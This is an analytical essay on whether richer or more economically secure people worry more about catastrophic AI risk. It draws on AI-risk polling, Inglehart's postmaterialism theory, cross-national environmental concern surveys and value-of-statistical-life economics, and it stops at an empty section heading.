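# Material security and public concern about catastrophic AI risk

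## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Pollsters have asked the public about it regularly since 2023, and large shares of Americans say it worries them. An old intuition in the social sciences is that people who are worried about next month's rent have little attention to spare for distant catastrophes. If that is right, concern about catastrophic AI risk should rise with income and fall in hard times.

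The best-known version of this intuition comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people who grow up secure come to value self-expression and quality of life over economic and physical safety. He called this outlook postmaterialism. If insecure people worry less about catastrophes, and AI puts many people out of work, public support for AI safety could weaken just as the technology grows more powerful.

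Nobody can test the claim in that form, because "better off" and "worry" each cover several things. Material security means having, and expecting to keep, enough income, savings and work to meet one's needs. Researchers usually use household income, which pollsters routinely record, but it is a rough measure. A retired couple with a modest pension and no mortgage may be more secure than a freelance designer who earns twice as much but has no savings and is losing clients to AI tools. Researchers can also look at the risk of losing one's job, how secure people say they feel or, when comparing countries, national wealth. An income gradient is a pattern in which an answer rises or falls with respondents' income.

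### What a worried answer means

Surveys about AI risk measure at least four things. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think the harm is. Priority is how high they rank the issue against others, such as prices or jobs. Policy support is whether they back a particular measure, such as a law requiring AI companies to meet safety standards. A person can be high on one of these and low on another. For example, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a hundred may worry about it a lot, while someone who puts it at one in three may worry little because there seems to be nothing to do about it.

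On April 3, 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults "how concerned, if at all," they were about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent answered very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Respondents can read this question in two ways. They can weigh how bad the outcome would be by how probable they think it is, or they can report only how terrible it would be if it happened. On the second reading, even someone who finds the idea far-fetched might sensibly answer "very concerned". Since it sounds callous to be unconcerned about the end of humanity, the wording probably pushes the figures up somewhat. It could also distort the relationship between income and concern. If poorer and richer people held identical views but tended to read the question differently, their answers would show a gap that had nothing to do with material security.

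YouGov addressed part of this problem within days. In a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens, it first asked how likely people thought it was that AI would end humanity, then put the concern question only to those who had not called it impossible (10% had). It also listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction. The totals hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. This is decent evidence that question order had not inflated the first result. It does not settle which reading people had in mind, because the filter removed only those who thought it impossible that AI would end humanity.

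In the same poll, people's concern about a threat sometimes differed widely from how likely they thought it was. Among Americans, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI the figures were almost equal, at 44% and 46%. Age groups differed much more on concern than on perceived likelihood. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of people aged 65 and over, a gap of 33 points. The gap was 17 points (30% against 13%) on whether humanity was likely to end within a decade. Income groups could also differ more on concern than on perceived likelihood.

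Pollsters can measure perceived likelihood more cleanly by asking only about it, as YouGov did in its British daily question of September 10, 2026, which asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Even careful readers confuse concern with perceived likelihood. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, took this to mean that 73% "believe there is a risk", which may be true but is not what Quinnipiac asked.

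Fewer people make AI a political priority than believe it threatens humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can fear extinction and still put grocery prices and health care ahead of it. Support for policies can exceed concern. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI developers even if they slowed development, while 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of adults wanted the standards without being worried about survival. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026), from a firm that tests political messages, also found that respondents backed six AI policies whether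 or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

### People, countries and hard times

Once researchers have chosen a measure of concern, they can study how it relates to material security in three ways. They can compare richer and poorer people within one country, compare richer and poorer countries, or follow the same people before and after an economic shock such as a layoff or a recession. A result from one comparison may not hold for the others, so country averages alone can't show how security relates to concern among individuals.

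W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* shows that a correlation among groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation among individuals. In the 1930 US census, immigrants were somewhat more likely than other people to be illiterate, with a correlation of +0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. Across the 48 states, however, the correlation was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Both figures are correct, and the usual explanation is that immigrants settled mostly in states where literacy among the native-born was high. Someone who saw only the state figures might wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

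Robinson also gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it reads:

r = η<sub>X</sub> η<sub>Y</sub> r<sub>e</sub> + √(1 − η<sub>X</sub>²) √(1 − η<sub>Y</sub>²) r<sub>w</sub>

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r<sub>e</sub> the correlation between group averages, and r<sub>w</sub> the average correlation among individuals inside each group. Each η runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly a trait clusters by group. In an invented example, income clusters heavily by country (η = 0.7) and concern about AI only a little (η = 0.3). Richer countries worry less (r<sub>e</sub> = −0.6), but inside the average country richer people worry slightly more (r<sub>w</sub> = +0.1). Then r is 0.21 × (−0.6) + 0.68 × 0.1, or about −0.06. With data on the same people, a researcher comparing country averages would find a strong negative relation, one studying the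 average country would find a weak positive one, and one pooling everybody would find almost none.

In the United States, richer states vote Democratic although richer people lean Republican. Gelman, Park and colleagues found in *Rich state, poor state, red state, blue state* that rich people are much more likely than poor people to vote Republican in poor states, but that income has very little to do with the vote in rich states such as Connecticut. Concern about AI might likewise vary steeply with income in one country and not at all in another.

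Following the same people over time removes many of these difficulties. Losing a job doesn't change a person's sex, schooling or childhood, so none of these can explain a change in their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), for example, reports answers about AI from 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in the spring. But probably only a few dozen people in a group of that size lose their work within four months. AI news also changes everyone's answers in the meantime, so the useful comparison is between those who lost work and those who kept it. A null result would not refute every version of the claim, because a layoff at 45 should change little if security works through upbringing, as Inglehart thought. If it works through attention, the effect should show up quickly.

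### Who is in each income group

Richer and poorer people also differ in education and age, and often in sex and party, and each of these may shape their answers about AI. Controlling for a trait means comparing people who share it but differ in income. A regression can control for several traits at once by estimating how much the answer changes with income while holding the other traits constant.

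Concern can vary with income partly because richer and poorer groups differ in other ways, such as sex and party. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 40% of people in households under $50,000 were very concerned about AI in general, compared with 31% in households over $200,000. The gaps between women (44%) and men (32%) and between Democrats (49%) and Republicans (28%) were wider. If women made up 60% of the poorest group and 40% of the richest, the sex gap alone would account for 2.4 points of the 9-point income gap.

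Demographic differences between richer and poorer people can also hide a link between material security and concern. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those 65 and over. A hypothetical country might have only these two age groups, with the same rates of concern in its poorer half and rates 6 points higher at each age in its richer half because of security. If the poorer half is evenly split by age, 45% of it is concerned. If the richer half is 30% young and 70% old, its figure is 0.3 × 66 + 0.7 × 36, which is also 45%. The raw table would show no difference between the halves, although security raised concern in both age groups.

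Which controls matter depends on the measure and the year. According to the literature review in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), older people, conservatives and people with less formal education report more apprehension about AI. Concern about extinction, however, is higher among younger people, and its political pattern has changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives in 2023, and at 61% and 44% in 2026. Leaving politics out of the analysis would have distorted the results little in 2023 but could distort them considerably now.

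In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. had 403 Americans rate 16 concerns in October 2025 and regressed their average rating on twelve traits. Household income had no detectable effect. Women and spiritual people worried slightly more, and the model explained 8% of the variation. This is only weak evidence against an income gradient in catastrophic concern, because the average combines deepfakes and plagiarism with superintelligence, and because the model includes social class as well as income, so any effect of material security may be split between the two.

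Controls can also remove part of the effect being studied. If material security raises concern partly by helping people attend university, where they learn to take remote risks seriously, then holding education constant removes that part. A good study reports the gradient both with and without controls, because the two measure different things.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Polls usually include few rich people, and percentages from small groups vary widely by chance. In a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a percentage p is √(p(1 − p)/n), and for the difference between two groups the squared errors add. For groups of 600 and 100, with opinion in both near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/600 + 0.25/100) = 0.054. Multiplying by 1.96, for the usual 95% level, gives 10.6 points. So even if the two groups hold the same views, their poll results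 will differ by up to about 11 points in 19 polls out of 20. Almost all of this error comes from the group of 100. Raising the larger group to 6,000 people would reduce the figure only to 9.9 points.

Weighting widens the margin of error further. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes estimates less precise than the sample size suggests. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey, so its 1,320 interviews are about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample. With the same design effect, the margin of error on the difference between the groups of 600 and 100 rises from 11 points to about 14. Margins also grow quickly in subgroups. For a March poll, AP-NORC (2026) reports ±4.0 points for all 1,150 adults, ±5.9 for the 534 Democrats and ±8.8 for the 239 independents.

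In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 15% of people with family incomes under $50,000 and 21% of those above $100,000 picked AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. The simple claim predicts this kind of rise, but the groups held only 450 and 242 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of 6 points before weighting and 8 after it. Another 144 of the 1,128 respondents were in no income group, presumably because they had not given their income. YouGov also recruits from a panel that anyone can join, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because their members can differ from the public in ways that a margin of error does not reflect.

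The same arithmetic also weakens confident claims of no difference, because with a margin of 11 points, a true gap of 5 points would usually go undetected.

### The rival predictions

The simple claim is that concern rises with security. If so, concern should rise with income even after controlling for other factors, people in richer countries should worry more, and people who lose their jobs should become less worried.

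There is a serious case for the reverse, since people with less may have more to lose from AI and less power over it. A professor commenting on Quinnipiac University's April 2025 poll noted that lower-income Americans tended to see AI as a threat and higher-income Americans as a benefit. If that general wariness extends to catastrophe, concern should fall as income rises and increase after a layoff.

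Concern could also be unrelated to material security. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, and people's views of it may depend more on age, politics and the news than on their finances. Showing this takes large samples and narrow margins of error, because a small poll that finds no significant gap can't rule out that concern rises or falls modestly with security.

Finally, the answer may depend on what the pollster measures. Poorer people might worry more than richer people about AI in general and think catastrophe just as likely, yet give it lower priority because rent and food come first. A recession could then make AI risk a lower priority without changing people's concern about it, or even their support for safety laws.

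## Values and environmental concern in rich and poor countries

Pollsters have asked about catastrophic AI risk for only a few years, but about the environment for decades and in dozens of countries. Climate change resembles an AI catastrophe in that most of the harm lies in the future, no one person can prevent it, and preventing it costs money now. If material security makes people care more about dangers of this kind, environmental surveys should show it. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s over whether they do, and the argument starts from Inglehart's theory of values.

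### How security might change values

Inglehart built his theory on two assumptions. The scarcity hypothesis holds that people most value whatever they lack or fear losing. People who are unsure of having enough food care most about food, while people who have always had enough care more about other things, such as a say in how the country is run. The socialisation hypothesis holds that people form their basic values before adulthood and largely keep them. A woman who grew up hungry in the 1930s may still put economic safety first in the 1970s, even though she owns a house and has a pension.

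If both assumptions hold, a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Suppose that postmaterialists make up 5% of the oldest third of a country's adults, 15% of the middle third and 30% of the youngest, or 17% overall. Thirty years later, the oldest group has died and a new group has reached adulthood, 40% of them postmaterialists. The overall share is now 28%, although no individual's values have changed.

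Inglehart identified postmaterialists with a short question, whose wording appears in *The development of global environmental concern during the last three decades* (Franzen and Bahr, 2024). Respondents choose their country's highest and second-highest priority from four goals: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. Order and prices are materialist goals, and the other two are postmaterialist. The score is the number of postmaterialist goals chosen, from 0 to 2. A nurse who picks rising prices and freedom of speech scores 1, which puts her in the mixed group. If inflation falls and she picks more say in government instead of prices, she scores 2 and is classed as a postmaterialist. Four of the six possible pairs are mixed, so someone answering at random would have a two-in-three chance of landing in the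 mixed group.

The largest body of evidence for the theory comes from surveys of several hundred thousand people in six West European countries, held almost every year from 1970 to 2008. *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* (Inglehart and Norris, 2017) summarises the results. Younger generations were more postmaterialist than older ones at the start, and each generation was still about as postmaterialist almost forty years later. This is good evidence that people do not simply become more materialist with age. Inglehart also founded the World Values Survey, which compares rich and poor countries. He and Norris concluded that postmaterialist values had not emerged in low-income countries and were most common among younger and more secure people in rich ones.

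Values also moved with the economy. The six populations became more materialist between 1970 and 1980, during a major recession, and the postmaterialist share recovered along with incomes. Inglehart and Norris therefore think that security in childhood has a lasting effect on values, while current conditions have a briefer one. A layoff at 45 could change someone's answers, though the change might fade once they found work.

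The index may exaggerate or even reverse such swings, because its list of goals includes fighting rising prices but not protecting jobs. Anyone who leaves out prices must choose two of the other three goals, and every such pair contains at least one postmaterialist goal. So a man who loses his factory job in a year of low inflation, and would put jobs first if he could, scores at least 1 unless he picks prices. The political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt made this objection in 1991, arguing that much of the apparent rise in postmaterialism during the 1980s came from falling inflation and high unemployment. The 1970s can't settle the dispute, since inflation was high in that decade and both accounts predict a materialist swing. The index is better for comparing people in one year than for comparing years, so the differences between generations are more reliable. Young and old people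 interviewed in the same year face the same inflation and choose from the same list.

By 2017 Inglehart thought that the long shift towards postmaterialism had reversed. He and Norris argued that growth had made most people in rich countries more secure for about 35 years after the Second World War, but that almost all the gains of the next 35 years had gone to those at the top. People with less education lost real income and job security, and support grew for what Inglehart and Norris call populist authoritarian parties. The Danish People's Party, for example, went from 7% of the vote in 2004 to 27% in 2014, with a deep recession between the two elections.

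A person's own finances were a weak predictor of whether they voted for populist parties, which is surprising for a theory about security. Inglehart and Norris cite an analysis of the European Social Survey in 32 countries, in which all five cultural variables predicted support for these parties but employment status was the only one of five economic variables that did. They argue that values determine which people vote for such parties, while falling security makes everyone somewhat more likely to. They call this explanation tentative because they had no long series of surveys on these votes and because immigration also rose over the same years. If they are right, income could matter little in any single poll about AI, yet widespread job loss could still change answers across the whole country.

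### Environmental concern and national wealth

Inglehart counted environmental protection among the things people turn to once they feel secure. In four countries with environmentalist parties, people who chose two postmaterialist goals were five to twelve times as likely to intend to vote for those parties as people who chose none.

Economists expect richer people to care more about the environment for a simpler reason, known as the affluence hypothesis. Richer people can afford more of most things they want, including clean air and water, which people pay for through prices and taxes. This explanation requires no change in values. Both accounts predict that concern rises with wealth, but only the affluence hypothesis predicts this among people who hold the same values.

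The first large international survey, Gallup's 1992 Health of the Planet survey of 24 rich and poor countries, seemed to contradict both. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Angela Mertig found that agreement with most of its statements expressing environmental concern was higher in countries with lower income per head. They concluded that environmental concern had become global and was no longer confined to rich countries or the elites within them. In 1994 Steven Brechin and Willett Kempton used similar evidence to challenge Inglehart's postmaterialism thesis. Inglehart's own World Values Survey data only partly supported the thesis, because people in some developing countries were also highly concerned.

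Inglehart replied that people in rich countries care about the environment because their values have changed, while people in poor countries care because their rivers are dirty and their cities are smoky. Even people with materialist values want clean drinking water. Researchers call this explanation the "objective problems, subjective values" hypothesis. It saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because almost any pattern across countries now fits unless researchers also measure how bad the local environment is.

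In *Environmental Attitudes in Cross-National Perspective* (2010), Franzen and Meyer measured environmental concern using the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research teams put the same questions to random samples in many countries. Its environmental surveys contain nine statements and questions, each with five possible answers, which Franzen and Meyer add up into an index from 9 to 45. This index covers more than the worry that pollsters ask about in AI surveys.

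Franzen and Meyer analysed the index with a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of personal and national traits together:

Y<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>0j</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>·income<sub>ij</sub> + … + ε<sub>ij</sub>

β<sub>0j</sub> = γ<sub>0</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>·GDP<sub>j</sub> + … + u<sub>j</sub>

Y<sub>ij</sub> is the score of person i in country j. Each country has its own baseline β<sub>0j</sub>, which may depend on its GDP per head. β<sub>1</sub> is the effect of a person's income relative to others in the same country. The remaining terms cover chance and other traits, such as age and education. This design avoids the error Robinson described of inferring differences between individuals from country averages.

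In the 2000 survey, each extra $1,000 of GDP per head was associated with 0.12 more points on the index. The United States was about $30,000 per head richer than the Philippines, which implies a gap of 3.7 points. The actual gap was 3.5. Within a country, one standard deviation more household income was associated with only 0.43 more points, so two households would have to be almost nine standard deviations apart in income to differ by the 3.7 points predicted between the two countries.

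National wealth nevertheless explains little of the difference in concern between individuals. Differences between countries made up only 15% of the variation in the index, and the rest was among people within countries. GDP per head accounted for 63% of the variation between countries, or about a tenth of the total.

Later surveys gave similar country-level results. Franzen and Vogl (2013), in *Two decades of measuring environmental attitudes*, repeated the analysis with the 2010 survey, and Franzen and Bahr did so with the 2020 survey. The table below compares the three analyses. For each, it gives the effect of personal income as the fraction of a standard deviation by which concern rises when household income is one standard deviation higher.

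| Survey | Analysis | Countries surveyed | Correlation of average concern with GDP per head | Effect of own income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Franzen and Meyer | 26 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 2010 | Franzen and Vogl | 33 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 2020 | Franzen and Bahr | 29 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.08 moves someone from the middle of their country's ranking to about the 53rd percentile, and an effect of 0.02 barely moves them. All three models control for education and postmaterialist values, so their estimates exclude any influence income has through either. The 2020 model also controls for trust in science, the news media and other institutions, which may be why its estimate is the smallest. Education mattered much more than income. In the 2010 survey, people with a university degree scored 8.9 points higher on an index rescaled to 0–100 than people with no more than primary schooling, while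 one standard deviation more income added 0.8 points.

Values had an effect separate from that of income. In 2010, each postmaterialist goal a respondent chose was associated with a concern score 2.6 points higher, about three times the effect of one standard deviation of income. This supports part of Inglehart's theory, but only weakly, because values and concern are both attitudes reported in the same interview, and either could shape the other. The theory had less support at the country level, where the share of postmaterialists had no detectable effect on concern once Franzen and Meyer controlled for GDP.

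Their test of the "objective problems" reply gave a mixed result. At the same level of wealth, people in countries with worse air, water and soil were no more concerned, and Franzen and Vogl found no effect of environmental quality either. But people who thought their own surroundings were in bad shape were clearly more concerned. Inglehart would expect this, though worried people may also be quicker to notice litter and smog. In *A cross-national perspective on youth environmental attitudes* (2010), teenagers and young adults had greener attitudes in countries with more environmental problems, but also in countries with more natural riches. For AI the reply may matter less, since nobody can see or smell a growing risk of extinction.

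The American results differ from the international ones. In 2010 concern still rose with income in the United States, but an extra $50,000 a year went with only about 3 more points on the 100-point index, where the standard deviation was 15. In the 2020 sample, Franzen and Bahr detected no effect of income or education after controlling for party and trust. Republicans scored 0.6 standard deviations below Democrats. The sample of 753 people could have been too small to detect a modest effect of income, but party clearly mattered far more.

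Comparisons over time weaken the affluence hypothesis further. Between 1993 and 2010 most countries in the ISSP became richer, and concern fell in nearly all of them. Franzen and Vogl followed 25 countries across the surveys and compared each country with itself, which removes fixed differences such as climate or culture. After allowing for the general decline, they found that concern fell less in countries whose economies grew more. They describe the effect as about 7 points of concern for every percent of growth, but because they used the logarithm of GDP, the correct figure is about 0.07. (Franzen and Bahr make a similar mistake with the 2020 data.) Growth of 20%, the average from 1993 to 2000, would raise concern by about 1.3 points, but the general decline over those years was 3.2 points. Some of the difference between rich and poor countries may therefore come from things that accompany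 wealth but change more slowly than incomes, such as schools and a free press.

### Worry, sacrifice and priority

Dunlap and Mertig found more concern in poorer countries, while the ISSP researchers found more in richer ones, partly because they asked about different things. The ISSP index contains no question about how worried respondents are. Four of its nine items concern sacrifice, such as paying much higher prices or accepting a lower standard of living to protect the environment. Two set the environment against prices, jobs or economic growth. The other three ask whether science will solve environmental problems, whether people worry too much about the harm progress does, and whether one person can do much about the environment.

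A poor person who fears for the environment might well score low on the sacrifice and trade-off items. Franzen and Vogl recalculated their models without the four sacrifice items, and the effects of both national and personal income remained. But the shortened index still included the trade-off items, so the check does not show that richer people worry more.

When pollsters ask about worry directly, people in poorer countries often report as much as people in richer ones, or more. *Do “environmental losers” pay the price?* (Moroni and Dotti Sani, 2024) cites a 2015 study by Lo and Chow, which found that people in affluent countries rated climate change as more important, while people in poorer countries saw it as a greater risk. Moroni and Dotti Sani's own analysis of the 2020 ISSP survey found that average concern varied little between 27 countries, from 3.2 to 4.3 on a five-point scale.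 Concern about one problem also need not reduce concern about others. GlobeScan's *Environmental Worries Outpace Socio-economic Concerns* reports that, in an online survey of nearly 30,000 people in 31 countries and territories, respondents were more likely to rate environmental problems as very serious than social and economic ones. People in emerging economies tended to be slightly more concerned than others about the social and economic problems. Respondents can call every problem serious without having to choose between them, so such ratings show little about what they would give up.

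Moroni and Dotti Sani found that personal and national wealth were related in opposite ways to people's willingness to pay to protect the environment. They averaged people's willingness to pay much higher prices and much higher taxes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Within countries, the richest fifth scored 0.25 higher than the poorest fifth, after controls for age, sex, education and concern. Willingness to pay also rose more with concern among the richest fifth than among the poorest. But people in richer countries appeared less willing to pay than equally concerned people in poorer ones.

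That last result depends heavily on how concerned people are. In the model that lets the effect of GDP vary with concern, the effect equals −0.470 + 0.138 × concern. At the lowest level of concern, 1, it is −0.33, so the least concerned people are much less willing to pay in rich countries. At 5 it is +0.22. The effect is zero at 3.4, and average concern was above that in many of the countries. National wealth therefore made little difference to the average respondent's willingness to pay, and the apparent reluctance to pay in rich countries comes mostly from people who don't care much about the environment.

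India's exclusion may also help to explain why Franzen and Bahr found a positive effect of GDP in the same wave of surveys. India is among the poorest countries in the data, and its respondents were the most willing to pay. Franzen and Bahr left it out of their models because Indian respondents' answers to the nine items were barely correlated, which suggests that they understood some items differently from people elsewhere. With fewer than thirty countries, leaving out one unusual case can change the results, even though Franzen and Bahr found that no single remaining country drove theirs.

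A much larger survey found that people in poorer countries were more willing to give up money. Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes. The figure was 93% in Myanmar, 48% in the United States and 31% in Egypt. On average, the share willing to give was about 4 percentage points lower in a country twice as rich as another, and about half a point higher for each degree Celsius hotter a country was.

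Andre and colleagues suggest that people in rich countries, whose way of life depends more on fossil fuels, see the necessary changes as too drastic. They also point out that poorer and hotter countries are more exposed to the damage. The wording may matter too, since the ISSP asks about "much higher" prices, which are harder to bear on a small budget, while 1% of income is a smaller sum for people who earn less. Some respondents may also find it hard to refuse. Interviewers usually telephoned people in rich countries and visited them in poor ones, where saying no may feel ruder. But that can't be the whole explanation, since interviewers used the telephone in Myanmar and visited people in Egypt.

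It is also unclear how well saying yes to giving 1% of one's income predicts what people would pay. Andre and colleagues tested this in the United States by asking respondents to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who had said they would give the 1% donated $81 more on average than those who had not. This is decent evidence that the answers reflect Americans' willingness to give, but it does not show that a yes means the same in Myanmar.

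In the same interviews, Andre and colleagues found no detectable relationship between GDP per head and the share who thought that people in their country should try to fight global warming, or the share who wanted their government to do more. In Portugal only 58% would give 1% of their income, but 96% wanted more from the government. In Denmark 72% would give 1%, and only 73% wanted more from the government, perhaps because many Danes thought it was already doing a lot. Depending on which question they picked, a researcher could use these interviews to argue that people in poor countries care more about the climate than people in rich countries, or that they care about as much.

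Countries ranked differently again on how much priority people gave the environment. When the 2020 ISSP survey asked people to name their country's most important problem, the most common answer in most countries was health, as one would expect in a pandemic. Australians most often named the environment, and people in Japan, Spain, Croatia, South Korea and Thailand named the economy. Indians, who were the most willing to pay higher prices and taxes for the environment, most often named poverty.

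None of the nine ISSP items on the environment mentions future generations. The closest is the statement that "we worry too much about the future of the environment" and too little about prices and jobs. In 2020, 49% of Americans, 53% of Japanese and 57% of Germans disagreed with it, a higher share in each country than in 2010. Franzen and Vogl's shortened index, which includes this item, rose with both personal and national income. That is weak evidence that richer people care more about those who will live later, because a grandmother who is behind on her rent may agree with the statement for that reason, however much she loves her grandchildren.

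The 1% question doesn't involve a choice between the future and prices or jobs, but it doesn't mention future generations either. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions now will go to people who are young or not yet born, yet willingness to pay was higher in poorer countries than in richer ones. Some respondents in poorer countries may have been thinking of droughts and floods they had already lived through. But the results make it hard to believe that only people in rich countries will give something up for benefits that will come mostly after they die.

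## Safety as a good that richer people buy more of

The affluence hypothesis treats a clean environment as something people buy when they can afford it. Some economists make the stronger claim that as people get richer, further purchases do less for them and staying alive is worth more. An extra $5,000 may let a family on $20,000 a year repair the car and go back to the dentist, while a family on $200,000 may hardly notice it. Either family would lose everything by dying, and the richer one has a more comfortable life to lose. On this argument, a rich person should be less willing than a poor one to accept a given chance of an AI catastrophe, even if they agree on the odds and hold the same values.

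### What people pay for a smaller chance of dying

Economists measure the demand for safety with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If a roofer needs at least an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that raises his annual risk of a fatal fall by 1 in 10,000, his VSL is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Ten thousand such roofers would together forgo $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer VSLs from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, from what people spend on safer products, and from surveys that ask what people would pay for a lower risk. People with little money can't give up much of it, so a low VSL doesn't mean they care little about staying alive.

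The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, someone with twice the income would pay twice as much for the same cut in risk, which is the same share of income. Economists call a good a luxury only if its income elasticity is above 1. This threshold matters for AI because a technology that raised everyone's income by the same percentage would also bring more dollars to richer people. They would be warier of risking catastrophe for that gain only if their VSL rose faster than their incomes.

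Most estimates fall near or below that line. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys from many countries and put the elasticity at about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. At 0.55, doubling a person's income raises the VSL by only 46%. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* (2025) pools 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. Most of its elasticities are at or slightly above 1. They range from 1.16 to 2.14 among low- and middle-income countries and from −0.6 to 1.5 among rich ones, where most are too imprecise to support a conclusion. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives 1 as the default, with 0.5 as a check for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones.

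Nearly all this evidence compares countries by GDP per head, so Robinson's warning about group averages applies. The evidence cannot show how much more a rich American would pay for safety than a poor one. The comparison between countries is also rough. The OECD's base VSL is $8.5 million for the United States and $8.4 million for the European Union, although GDP per head is much higher in the United States. When the OECD used only changes within countries over time, the estimated elasticity was 1.6, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8.

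Some safety is also a shared good. A driver can buy a car with better brakes, but nobody can buy private protection from human extinction. Economists have closely studied another shared good, ecosystems. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (2023) reports an income elasticity of willingness to pay for the benefits of nature of 0.65 in samples up to 2010 and 0.53 in later ones. This means richer people would pay more, but a smaller share of their income. These figures are only a loose guide to AI risk, since losing an ecosystem is different from dying.

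### The formula and a worked example

Health care rose from 5.2% of American spending in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. Many economists pointed to expensive new medical technology, but Hall and Jones argued in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that this was only part of the explanation, because nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists. The share had also risen in almost every rich country, although these countries pay for care in very different ways. Hall and Jones proposed that as a population grows richer, it would sensibly choose to spend a larger share of its income on living longer.

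Their argument starts from a formula for how much good a year of life does a person who consumes an amount c:

u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1−γ)

γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar does them a quarter as much good if γ = 2, and half as much if γ = 1. With γ = 1, the formula becomes u(c) = ū + log c. Being dead counts as zero, so the constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive. The constant matters here because people are choosing between more consumption and more life. It makes no difference in most of economics, where they choose between ways of living.

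Dividing u(c) by the good that one more unit of consumption does, c<sup>−γ</sup>, turns a year of life into an amount of consumption. Dividing again by c expresses it as a number of years' consumption:

v(c) = ū·c<sup>γ−1</sup> + 1/(1−γ)

Jones (2023) fitted this formula to the United States in *The A.I. Dilemma*. A VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With c = 1 as the American average and γ = 2, ū must be 7, so v(c) = 7c − 1. A year of life is then worth 2.5 years of their own consumption to someone at half the average and 13 to someone at twice the average.

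The same numbers give the largest risk of death worth taking in a one-off gamble that either kills a person at once or doubles their consumption for good. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of death is below 1 − u(c)/u(2c). At average consumption, u(1) is 6 and u(2) is 6.5, so the limit is 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7%. The table repeats the calculation at other levels of consumption, and for γ = 1, where ū = 6 gives the same value of life at average consumption.

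| Consumption (US average = 1) | Value of a year of life, γ = 2 | Largest risk worth taking, γ = 2 | Value of a year of life, γ = 1 | Largest risk worth taking, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 16.7% | 5.3 years | 11.6% |
| 1 | 6 years | 7.7% | 6 years | 10.4% |
| 2 | 13 years | 3.7% | 6.7 years | 9.4% |

If γ = 2, the poorest of the three people would accept more than four times as much risk as the richest, but if γ = 1, all three would accept about the same risk.

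Estimates of the VSL can help choose between these cases. At average American consumption, the formula implies an elasticity of γ + 1/6, which is about 2.2 for γ = 2 and 1.2 for γ = 1. The OECD's figures are much closer to 1.2. Masterman and Viscusi's estimate of 0.55 for affluent countries would require γ to be about 0.4. The pattern then reverses, because the largest risks worth taking become 9%, 13% and 16%, and the richest person is the most willing to gamble.

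That seriously weakens the claim that richer people should be warier of AI, but doesn't refute it. Much of the other evidence on γ, from how people save, invest and work, puts it above 1. Jones also points out that with γ at 1 or below, any chance of extinction short of certainty would be worth taking for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. This is a good reason to distrust low values of γ when the possible gain is enormous, but a weaker one when comparing people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, such as a nurse and a surgeon.

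### Jones on growth and extinction

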